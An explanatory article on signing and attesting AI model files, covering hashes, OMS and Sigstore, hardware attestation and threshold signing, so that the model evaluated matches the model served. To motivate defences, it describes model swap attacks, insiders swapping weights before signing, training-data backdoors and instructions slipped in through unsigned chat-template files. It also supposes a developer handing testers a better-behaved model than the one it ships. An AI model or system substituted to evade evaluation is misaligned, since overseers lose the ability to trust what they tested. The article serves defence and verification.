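# Signing and attesting AI models so that the model evaluated is the model served

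## What has to match between the model tested and the model served

Model signing and attestation are ways to establish that the AI model answering users is the same one that was tested. Both come from software security, where developers sign programs before distributing them and computers can report which code they loaded at startup. Before a model is released, the developer, and sometimes an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute, runs safety evaluations, including tests of whether the model will help with a cyberattack. The developer then publishes the results under the model's name. Those results apply to the public service only if it runs the same files the testers ran, and readers usually can't check that it does.

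A model's core is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. These can take up a lot of storage, with the open model Kimi K2 coming to 554 GB in a benchmark by Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells verifiable AI hosting. Running a model also requires a configuration file that gives the network's dimensions, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and a chat template that arranges conversations in the format used in training. Together, these files make up the artifact. The evaluated model is the exact artifact on which the testers ran their safety tests, and the served model is the exact artifact used to generate responses for users.

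A model's name does not identify exactly which artifact is being served. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, observe that a safety claim about a named system asserts both that a particular configuration passed the test and that people who use the name later will reach that same configuration. The second assertion can be false even if the test was sound. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it within four days, without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis also sent a fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify its backend. Even the steadiest of the six, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes. OpenAI does not document exactly what the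 code covers, and new hardware or serving software may change it, so the variation does not prove that any weights changed, but a customer cannot use the code to rule that out either.

### From the last training step to the user's screen

During training, the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and the team later picks one as its candidate for release, not necessarily the last. Neighbouring checkpoints have the same size and format and may differ in name only by a step number, so it is easy to release the wrong one by mistake. Someone could also do it deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, describe "model swap attacks", in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes its weights for the legitimate ones. They worry less about cruder edits. Setting weights to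 zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the level developers recorded during training. A competently trained substitute need not leave either trace, and nobody will find it by reading the weights. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

Engineers then assemble the artifact. If they package the right weights with an old tokenizer or last month's chat template, the model served can still differ from the one tested. An attacker might prefer to tamper at this stage, since adding an instruction to the template changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also treats a language model as weights together with code, both open to tampering.

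For the evaluation, testers load the artifact themselves or connect to a server where the developer has loaded it. If the server holds an earlier candidate, the testers may never notice. The developer may also keep fine-tuning during the tests and then ship a newer checkpoint than the one tested. A dishonest developer could give the testers a better-behaved model than the one it plans to sell, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner on the test stand than on the road.

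Model files often change format between evaluation and release. Many operators quantize the weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory and money. Different chips may also need differently prepared files. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a blog on AI, transcribed a talk in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says the company serves its Claude models on four families of chips, each with its own software stack. Because every conversion legitimately replaces one set of files with another, it is a convenient opportunity to swap in unauthorized files. During conversion, an operator may also compress the model more than the version the testers saw, without any ill intent.

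Developers of open models then upload the files to a public hub such as Hugging Face, while developers of closed models copy them to their own data centres or to a cloud partner. The people who receive the files often don't know the people who trained the model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing on a model hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its creators intended during training. An intruder who controls the hub, or any machine the files pass through, can replace them, and an interrupted copy can leave a mix of old and new files.

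Finally, a server loads the weights from disk into its processors' memory, and a router sends each user's question to one of many such servers. The disk may hold the wrong version. The router may send some users to a different model, because the company is trying one out on part of its traffic or because a cheaper model saves money. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users today cannot detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a model to cut costs, or an attacker who tampers with the output stream. Faults also happen without an attacker. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had begun signing all of its internal token traffic (the pieces of text passing into and out of its models) and that this had already caught one rare and harmless integrity glitch.

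### Hashes, signatures, Merkle trees and hardware attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 32 bytes long whether the input is a one-page chat template or half a terabyte of weights. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated one. Finding a second file with the same digest as a given file would take about 2^256 attempts. Someone who can prepare both files, such as a harmless model for the testers and a harmful one for later, would need only about 2^128 attempts, which is still far beyond any computer. Two people can compare 32 bytes instead of two copies of the weights. A developer can also publish a digest to bind itself to specific weights without revealing them, which cryptographers call a commitment.

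Comparing digests shows whether two models are identical, but not how much they differ. The digests differ whether one meaningless bit was flipped or the whole model was replaced, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the model was harmlessly converted or swapped for another.

A digest on a web page also doesn't show who put it there, and an attacker who can replace the files on a hub can probably replace the digest posted beside them. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other, then uses the private key and the digest to compute a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that digest, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for another digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends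 treating every signature as a claim by an identified party about an artifact. The claim may be simply that the model has this digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. Software developers call such a signed claim an attestation. The signature establishes who made the claim but not whether it is true, so anyone relying on it has to decide whether to trust the signer.

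Hashing a very large model as one lump is awkward, because checking any part of it means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the parts separately and then hashing the digests together, level by level, until one digest, the Merkle root, stands for everything. Take a model of four files and suppose that one byte of the tokenizer changes:

| Digest | Computed from | After the change |
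|---|---|---|
| a | weights, part 1 | same |
| b | weights, part 2 | same |
| c | tokenizer | different |
| d | chat template | same |
| ab | a and b | same |
| cd | c and d | different |
| root | ab and cd | different |

The change affects only the digests along one branch, up to the root. Someone who trusts the root and wants to check only the tokenizer needs that file and two digests, d and ab. They compute c from the file, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd, which must equal the root they trust. The saving grows with the number of parts. With about a million parts in a tree of pairs, a check needs 20 digests. Tinfoil cuts the disk into 4 KB blocks and groups digests by 128 instead of by two, so a 140 GB model needs only four levels and the tree adds about 0.8% to the files. A server can then check each block as it reads it.

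Hashes and signatures identify a file, but they do not show a distant user what a machine has loaded. The machine itself has to supply evidence of that. In its simplest form, hardware attestation has three steps. First, the machine measures its software by hashing the code and settings it is starting. Next, a chip signs the measurement with a private key that the manufacturer arranged for it to hold. Finally, a remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the digest that an approved machine should produce. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that defines the field's vocabulary, describes measurement in layers. Read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application.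 Nothing measures the start-up code, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer for that layer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of a funding agency that runs an AI model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or virtual machine that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor measures the serving program, the weights and the prompt template. It signs the result together with the time and a nonce, a fresh value that stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. An independent verifier compares the report with a reference manifest, a list of approved digests that the agency signed beforehand and put in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the agency had not published the list first, it could swap the model and then redefine which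 model was correct.

Hardware attestation normally covers the state of a machine at launch, as Tinfoil points out, but the server loads the weights from disk afterwards, so somebody has to extend the measurement to them. The whole scheme also depends on trusting the chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting on verifying AI development, adds that current designs typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

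### Three adversaries

How much protection these tools give depends on who is trying to swap the model. The weakest adversary is an outsider who alters files in transit, for instance by breaking into a hub or mirror site. This person can change every byte of the model but does not have the developer's private key, so a signature defeats the attack if the recipient checks it late enough to catch any change. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking it after the download and again just before loading the model into memory.

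An infrastructure operator, meaning whoever runs the machines, is harder to deal with. It may be a cloud company, or a hosting firm that offers somebody else's open model at a lower price. It may only want to save money, for example by serving a quantized copy when traffic is heavy. The operator controls the disk and usually the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, so it can pass a signature check and then change the disk contents. If the check runs on the operator's own machine, anyone relying on the result has to trust the operator. Tinfoil makes this argument in favour of its own product, but the argument is sound, and it is the main reason for moving from signatures to hardware attestation. Many large developers run at least some of their own servers, and in those cases the developer is also the operator.

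That leaves the insider at the developer, who can reach the weights before anyone has signed them and may also have the authority to sign on the developer's behalf. If the insider replaces the weights before the company signs them, every later check will pass even though the model is the wrong one. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, with some overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. They single out executives, who often have authority to override security controls and may influence the reviews meant to catch them, but also note that junior engineers have direct access to the training pipeline and less oversight. To counter model swaps, they propose signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development. Coalition for Secure AI recommends starting early because signatures made at the end of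 training and at publication let someone detect tampering between the two, which a single signature at publication would hide. Neither measure gives much protection against an insider who controls both signatures. Ristea and Mavroudis concede the same limit for hardware attestation, which gives no protection if the provider controls the entire attestation infrastructure.

Most mismatches may involve no adversary. Ristea and Mavroudis take routine maintenance as their baseline case, and a developer benefits from checking for mismatches even if it only catches its own mistakes.

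### Four claims about one digest

For a safety evaluation to bear on an answer that a user receives, four claims have to hold, all about the same digest:

1. Testers evaluated the artifact with this digest.
2. Someone with the authority to do so approved this digest for release.
3. The server loaded the artifact with this digest.
4. This answer came from that loaded artifact.

Evaluation, approval, loading and routing must all involve the same model, and each can fail while the other three hold. A correctly signed and loaded model may never have been tested. Testing a model also doesn't mean it was approved for release, because testers examine some models that should never go out, including versions with the safeguards removed to measure what the model can do. A server may load the approved model while the router sends the question to a different one.

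The evidence for the four is uneven. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives very little weight to evaluation results that a developer reports about itself. It proposes that a TEE hash the weights and code during the evaluation and again at deployment, which it estimated was then one to four years away. For the link between weights and answer, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has the hardware hash the weights once at start-up, then sign a separate statement tying each output to that hash. A proof of inference establishes the link mathematically, through cryptographic evidence that an answer came from the committed weights. Its overhead is high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a figure of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's prototype.

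A digest identifies a model but can't be used to tell whether the model is safe. All four claims can be true of a dangerous model if the evaluation was poor or the developer approved the model despite the results. They can also be true of a sabotaged model. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data, rather than swapped weights, as the main route for hidden tampering. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor planted this way is already in the weights when the developer computes the first digest, so signing preserves it.

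If a model is quantized after testing, the digest of the served files no longer matches the digest of the tested files. Someone then also has to claim that the served files were produced from the tested files by a stated procedure. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a new signature on every derived copy. This signature identifies who converted the model, but it is not evidence that the converted model would pass the same tests.

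## How a model's files are hashed and signed

Before a tester and a developer can compare models by digest, they have to agree on how to compute one digest for a whole directory of files. If the tester includes the README and the developer leaves it out, their digests will differ even though they hold the same model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS defines a signature file that travels with the model. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a free program called model-signing that creates and checks these files. Sigstore built it with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, according to *Taming the Wild West of ML*, its announcement of the first stable version.

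### From a directory to a signature file

A small model might be stored as four files: two weight files of 2.5 GB and 1.8 GB, a configuration and a tokenizer. The signing program first hashes each file, using SHA-256 unless the signer picks another function, and records the digests beside the file names in a list called the manifest.

Hashing is the slowest step, because the program has to read every byte. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation gives whole files as the default unit. The program can hash several files at once, but SHA-256 has to process each one from beginning to end, so a single huge file keeps one processor core busy while the others are idle. The signer can instead have the program split files into 1 GB pieces, called shards, and hash them in parallel. The manifest of the small model then has seven entries: three for the larger weight file, two for the other,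 and one each for the configuration and the tokenizer. Kimi K2, at 554 GB, would have at least 554 entries, which makes the signature file longer but still tiny compared with the weights.

Hashing a file in shards can save a lot of time. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives 50 GB as the largest single file that Hugging Face accepts. If one core hashes 1 GB a second, a file that size takes 50 seconds to hash whole, but about one second when split into shards across 50 cores, provided the disk can deliver the data that fast. The program skips sharding when it uses BLAKE3, a newer hash function that already spreads its work over many cores.

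*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on the CPU is too slow for signing and verifying models of a terabyte or more at every stage of their life, and proposes hashing on the GPUs that run the model. Hashing speed matters more for repeated checks than for the original signature. A developer can easily spare several minutes to hash a model once per release, but a company that starts hundreds of servers a day may be tempted to skip the check.

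The program then puts the manifest into canonical form, meaning one fixed order and layout. Without this step, two computers that list the same files in a different order would produce different digests for the same model. The program uses the ordered list to compute a root digest for the whole model, which a tester could quote in an evaluation report. The tester would also need to state the hashing settings, because hashing in shards and hashing whole files give different root digests for identical weights.

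Next, the program writes the result as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for signed claims about software, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four parts: the type of document, the subject (what the claim is about), the type of claim, and the claim itself, which the specification calls the predicate. For the small model, a simplified statement looks like this, with invented and shortened digests:

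```
document type:  in-toto statement, version 1
subject:        small-model            e4b9...
claim type:     OMS model signature, version 1.0
claim:
  hashing:      whole files, SHA-256
  ignored:      .git  .gitattributes  .github  .gitignore
  files:        config.json            5e1f...
                tokenizer.json         c07a...
                weights-1.safetensors  91d4...
                weights-2.safetensors  3b88...
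```

The program signs this statement and wraps it in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), along with the signature and a label for the statement's type. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (Li, 2025) quotes the code for this step, which converts the statement to text, combines it with the type label and signs the result with the private key. Signing the label as well stops an attacker from passing off the same signed text as a different kind of document.

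Finally, the program puts the envelope into a Sigstore bundle with the material a recipient needs to check the signature. This verification material may be a public key, a chain of certificates, or a short-lived certificate with an entry from a transparency log. The program saves the bundle as a separate file, by default `model.sig`, and leaves the model's files unchanged. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers this detached signature because storing signatures inside models would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

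### Checking the signature

The user has to tell the program whose signature to accept by giving it a public key, a root certificate, or an identity such as an email address together with the login service that verified it. According to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, verification has no sensible default, unlike signing. Anyone can sign a model with their own key and include the matching public key in the bundle, so a program that trusted any key in the bundle would accept forgeries signed this way.

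Verification then runs as follows:

1. The program opens the bundle and checks that the key or certificate belongs to the party the user named.
2. It checks the signature on the statement.
3. It reads the manifest from the statement and checks that the listed digests produce the root digest in the subject line.
4. It hashes the files on disk with the settings the signer used, which gives a second manifest.
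5. It compares the two manifests and rejects the model if any entry differs, is missing or is new.

Suppose someone edits one number in the small model's configuration, the maximum length of text that the model accepts. The comparison in step 5 then comes out like this:

| File | Digest in the signature | Digest on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5e1f... | a26c... | mismatch |
| tokenizer.json | c07a... | c07a... | match |
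| weights-1.safetensors | 91d4... | 91d4... | match |
| weights-2.safetensors | 3b88... | 3b88... | match |

The program rejects the whole model, although more than 99.9% of its bytes are correct. In a similar test, Red Hat signed a small IBM Granite model and then deleted its configuration file. The program reported only "Signature mismatch". According to Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added details of what caused the failure, which in the example is the digest of `config.json`.

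An attacker who edits the configuration could also put the new digest in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the statement and step 2 would fail. If the attacker signs the edited statement with another key, step 1 fails. To pass both steps, the attacker must be able to sign as the developer.

The verification program can have bugs. In version 1.0, after a failed verification, the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and returned a success code. Automated release systems normally read that code rather than the printed text, so a system built on version 1.0 could have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A company adopting any verifier would do well to test it first with a deliberately altered model to check that the release stops.

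The check also has to come before anything loads the files. Google warns that some model formats let an attacker hide code that runs on the machine that opens the file. A later check would come too late to prevent the damage. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that companies may want a separate rule against pickle, a Python format with this weakness, since a valid signature doesn't make such a file safe to open.

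### Unlisted and ignored files

An attacker might leave the four signed files unchanged and add a fifth. Strict verification would then fail, because the manifest computed from the disk would have an entry that the signed manifest lacks. But since version 1.1.0, users can set `--ignore-unsigned-files` to make the program ignore added files. With that option on, the program reports success because the four signed files still match.

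The risk of allowing unsigned files depends on the software that loads the model. If that software uses a separate chat template file in place of the one stored with the tokenizer, an attacker can add such a file and insert an instruction into every conversation without changing a signed byte. A small add-on weight file that the software loads automatically would be worse. Allowing unsigned files is therefore a poor fit for anyone trying to show that the served model is the evaluated model. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signing the folders of instructions and scripts that AI agents use, recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned additions.

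Extra files can be harmless, such as a licence or usage note that somebody adds after release, and the user can tell the program to ignore only those paths. The signer can also exclude paths, and the program excludes Git's version-control files by default. From version 1.1.0, the signature records which paths the signer excluded, and the verifier skips them automatically. This is convenient, but it lets the signer decide which files go unchecked. If a developer excluded the chat template, anyone could rewrite it and the model would still pass verification. A careful user therefore reads the list of ignored paths as well as the success message.

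The program stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, unless the user allows such links. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the instructions for its packaged NIM inference software, allows them.

A security scan or outside evaluation often comes after the developer has signed the model, and its author may want to store the result beside the model as a signed claim. Some projects collect such claims in one growing file. If the developer's signature covered that file, adding a claim would change the file's digest and break the signature on the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's discussion page, ralphbean therefore argues that the model signature should not cover other signed claims. Somebody could then delete an unwelcome claim without invalidating the model signature, so ralphbean says that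 users who care about a claim should require its presence in their own acceptance rules.

The standard's developers had earlier planned for the signature itself to include facts such as training data sources and the hardware used (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). That works well enough for facts the developer already knows at signing. Separate claims suit evaluations better, because the evaluator is often a different organisation with a different key and may finish weeks later. These claims are linked by the root digest, which each names as its subject.

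### Why one signature covers the directory

If a developer signs each file separately, every signed file from every release remains valid on its own. An attacker could then combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and all the signatures would pass even though nobody had tested that combination. Red Hat makes this objection to per-file signing. The Coalition for Secure AI objects that users would have to fetch many files and signatures and check each file separately.

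Packing the model into a single archive and signing that would also prevent mixing, but a manifest gives more detail. If the tested and served models have different manifests, an investigator can see at once whether the difference is in the weights or in a usage note, whereas two archive digests show only that something differs. Red Hat gives two other reasons against a single archive, neither quite right. It says that any small change means signing the whole archive again, but OMS also requires a new signature after any change. It also says that checking a single signature means loading everything into memory, but a hash function can read a large archive in small pieces, as the model-signing program does with files, 1 MB at a time.

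The Coalition also says a manifest lets users check only the files they need, for example when a hub offers the same model in several formats. The program's ordinary check is stricter, and in Red Hat's test one missing file caused it to fail.

For the format of the manifest and the envelope, the Coalition considered several existing standards before settling on OMS. SPDX, C2PA and OCI images could have replaced the in-toto statement as the way to write down the list of files, and PKCS#7 and COSE could have replaced the DSSE envelope:

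| Standard | Usual purpose | The Coalition's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | inventories of the components in a program | does more than a model signature needs |
| C2PA | records of where images and videos came from | does more than a model signature needs |
| OCI image | packages for software that runs in containers | does more than a model signature needs |
| PKCS#7 | signed email and documents | large signatures and slower processing |
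| COSE | signatures on data in CBOR, a compact binary format | complex to implement, especially in systems that don't use CBOR |

The Coalition concedes that PKCS#7 and COSE suit complex workflows with strict security requirements better than DSSE does. Its comparison isn't fully independent, since one of the paper's editors, Google's Mihai Maruseac, leads the model signing project. But the choice of format is mostly a matter of convenience, because any of them can tie a signer to the same SHA-256 digests and none would make it easier to swap the weights.

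A company that already distributes software as OCI images may want to distribute its models the same way. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the model-signing program, can sign such an image and then check that a local copy of the files matches it. It can also print a model's digest without signing anything, which helps a tester record what was on the disk.

### What a valid signature proves

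A signature that passes a strict check proves that someone able to sign as the named party signed the manifest. It also proves that, at the time of the check, the directory held exactly the listed files, unaltered, apart from anything on the ignored list. Either conclusion could be wrong only if the cryptography was broken, the checking program was faulty, or someone stole or misused the ability to sign.

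The party named in a signature may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the "Signed" badge on the company's catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check such a model against NVIDIA's certificate, which confirms that they have the files NVIDIA published. They would need a signature from Meta to confirm that NVIDIA received the right weights. NVIDIA also signs models only just before publication, so its signature can't be used to detect earlier tampering.

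Signatures also stay valid after a developer withdraws a model. If a developer replaces a dangerously flawed model with a corrected version, an attacker who controls a download site can put back the old files with their old signature. The program that checks signatures will accept them unless the user separately specifies which version to expect. Confirming that the served model is the one evaluated therefore requires matching its root digest to the one in the evaluation record, as well as checking the developer's signature.

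A signature doesn't show that anyone tested the model or that it performed well. According to NVIDIA's guide for agent skills, a security scan and a review come before signing, and the signature establishes only that the released skill is the one the company signed. A model's signature also doesn't cover anything stored outside the signed files, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or the program that runs the weights. Checking the signature doesn't rule out later changes to the files.

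Signing removes the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who verify the signature and who got the developer's key or certificate from somewhere the distributor doesn't control. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore overstates the protection when it writes that signing "completely" eliminates this risk. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models and signatures. An intruder with full control of that service might replace all three, so a user is safer with a copy of the certificate saved earlier or obtained from another source.

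### Three levels of maturity

The Coalition describes three levels at which an organisation can use signing. At level 1 (basic artifact integrity), the organisation signs a model as an opaque bundle of files, which ties the contents to a signer. At level 2 (signature chaining and lineage), it also signs the relationships between models, so that a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to the one it came from. At level 3 (structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration), signed records describe how the developer built the model and what properties it has, and software enforces rules based on those records. For example, a company could block any model that lacks a signed test result from its own quality team.

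Level 1 gives the evaluated model a fixed identity, but linking that identity to an evaluation and a release decision takes level 3 records. The Coalition expects organisations at different levels to deal with each other for some time. A company whose rules require level 3 must either refuse a level 1 supplier's model or rely on the little that the supplier signed.

### Who signs, and who checks

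NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt the format, and has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The program's first stable release, version 1.0, came out on 4 April 2025, and OpenSSF announced OMS as a formal specification on 25 June 2025. Version 1.0.1 restored support for signatures from the experimental version 0.2, which some publishers had already put into production. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package page for the release of 10 October 2025, still classes the software as alpha, although its developers promise a stable programming interface.

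IBM signs models in its open Granite family with the same tools. IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of changes that may break compatibility. Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes that trial, in which the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and shows visitors the result. Developers have to do almost nothing, so this is probably the quickest way to get many models signed. But the signature depends on the hub's login system, so if an attacker takes over a developer's account, the hub will sign whatever the attacker uploads.

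The biggest gap in model signing is at Hugging Face. In late 2025, ralphbean noted in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the hub had no feature for signing uploads, and that persuading it to add one was on the OMS roadmap. Developers can still upload a signature file next to a model, but visitors have to know to look for it. Many people also download a compressed copy made by somebody else, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*).

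These signers all offer models for download. OMS is less useful to users of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, who have no files to hash. The developer of a closed model could still use OMS internally, or give the signature to the cloud companies and outside testers who receive the files. Maruseac and colleagues thank people at Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several other companies for helping with the standard, but this doesn't show that those companies sign their own releases.

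*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers fetch models, found in July 2026 that publishers had adopted OMS, with NVIDIA as its example, but that enforcement during download was still manual. For example, NVIDIA's NIM software automatically compares checksums when it downloads a model, which catches damaged files. To check the signature, however, the user has to find a 64-character profile number, look up the matching version in a file inside the software package, download the model, the signature and the certificate, and run the model-signing program. As written, this procedure checks the fresh download, so the user still has to make sure that NIM is running the same files.

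Nobody seems to have measured how many downloaders run this check, but probably only a small minority do as long as the normal download works without it. Automatic checks exist in early form. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates signed models in Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run programs across large groups of servers. Red Hat sells a signing product that can also verify models, but the *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 still list that feature as a technology preview, meaning Red Hat doesn't yet support it for production use. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* favours putting the check in the component that downloads the weights before a server starts. The check then needs no action from the user, and a mismatch can stop the server from starting.

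## Who can sign a model and who can see that it was signed

All of these checks depend on only authorised people being able to sign as the developer. A developer can restrict who can sign, for example by locking up the key or requiring several people to take part. It can also make signatures visible to outsiders, so that they can spot one nobody approved. Advocates of model signing sometimes say this visibility prevents attacks when it can only reveal them.

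### Three ways to hold signing power

The oldest arrangement is to sign with a private key that the release team keeps in a file and uses for years. Anyone who copies the file can sign as the developer from any computer, and the developer may not notice. The SolarWinds attack, which the Coalition for Secure AI gives as an example of a leaked key, better illustrates tampering before signing. The intruders altered the company's program before its own build system signed it, so they did not need to steal the key.

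Long-lived keys are also slow to replace. On 31 March 2026, an OpenAI workflow for signing Mac apps, which had access to the signing certificate, downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. Six weeks later, OpenAI replaced its certificates in response to a second attack, which came through a set of libraries called TanStack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps, although the company had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. A model developer that changed its key would likewise have to get the new public key to every server and customer that checks its signatures.

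A hardware security module (HSM) makes the private key much harder to steal. This tamper-resistant device generates the key internally and signs whatever authorised users send it, without releasing the key. An intruder who breaks into an authorised computer can still send the module any digest and get back a valid signature, even for an untested model, because the module doesn't check whether a model has been tested. But the intruder can't copy the key, so they can sign only until the developer cuts off their access.

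Sigstore replaces the long-term key with a new key for each signature. Its signing program creates the key and obtains a certificate that ties it to a person's login or to an automated job. Evertrust, a company that sells certificate management software, says the certificate lasts about ten minutes. Google recommends this method as the default for models because, it says, the average developer doesn't want to manage keys and replace them after a break-in. The signer has no long-term key to lose, but anyone who takes over the login account can keep obtaining new certificates. Sigstore's *Threat Model* therefore recommends two-factor authentication for every account used to sign, but acknowledges that the login standard gives Sigstore no way to check for it.

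### From a login to a log entry

Suppose a developer's training job has just finished and is about to sign the resulting model with Sigstore:

1. The job obtains an identity token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. The token is a short signed statement of who or what has logged in. Here it names the automated job, which engineers call a workload identity. For a person it would give an email address.
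2. The signing program generates a key pair in memory and sends the public key, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, puts the identity and the public key into a certificate, and records the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs the model's manifest with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor adds an entry and returns evidence of when it did so.

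A recipient checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that it names the expected identity, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the signing time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Someone who recovers the private key a week later therefore can't use it to make a valid signature, but a signature made in time stays valid for years. Rekor v2, a newer version of the log, relies on a separate timestamp service for the signing time.

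According to Sigstore, the result guarantees that the signer successfully logged in under that identity at that time. It doesn't guarantee that the signer was entitled to log in or should have signed that model. How much an attacker gains depends on which part of the system they control:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| one login account | sign anything that account is trusted to sign |
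| an identity provider | sign as any of the provider's users |
| Fulcio | issue certificates in anyone's name |
| Rekor | falsify signing times or deny that valid signatures exist |
| Sigstore's own root keys | impersonate all of Sigstore's services |

The case in the last row would be the hardest to recover from, so Sigstore divides its root keys among five people at different companies and universities. Adding a new top-level key requires three of those people.

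### Requiring three signers out of five

A model developer can use the same arrangement, called threshold signing. Out of n authorised signers, any t must take part before recipients accept a signature. Suppose there are five signers and each is corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If the developer requires three signatures, a corrupt release needs at least three corrupt signers:

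- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.0012, or 1 in 860, against 1 in 20 for a single signer. The factor of 10 in the first line is the number of ways to pick three people out of five. A higher threshold lowers the risk further but makes it easier to block a release:

| Signatures required | Chance of enough corrupt signers | Refusals that block a release |
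|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.226 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003 | 1 |

In the first row, a company gives five engineers the same key, which is more than four times as risky as giving it to one. If all five must sign, a single illness or lost password stops the release. The 0.05 probability that a signer is corrupt is illustrative, and the result is sensitive to it. If the probability is 0.1, the chance of at least three corrupt signers rises about sevenfold, to 0.0086.

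The assumption of independence matters even more. In practice, signers may click to approve after seeing a digest and a note that the model has passed its evaluation, both supplied by the release pipeline. If someone has tampered with the pipeline, five honest people will approve the wrong model. If the probability of this is 0.02, the chance of a bad release is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 0.021, which is 18 times the earlier figure. Adding signers can't bring it below 0.02.

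The TanStack attack shows how a hijacked pipeline can produce valid signatures. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software build systems, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and the code planted files in a cache that the release job also used. When the release job loaded those files, code in them read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish malicious packages. The attacker released 84 of them on 11 May 2026, and the malware then infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. The signed records attached to the TanStack packages correctly named the project, the release job and the build service, so a recipient who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

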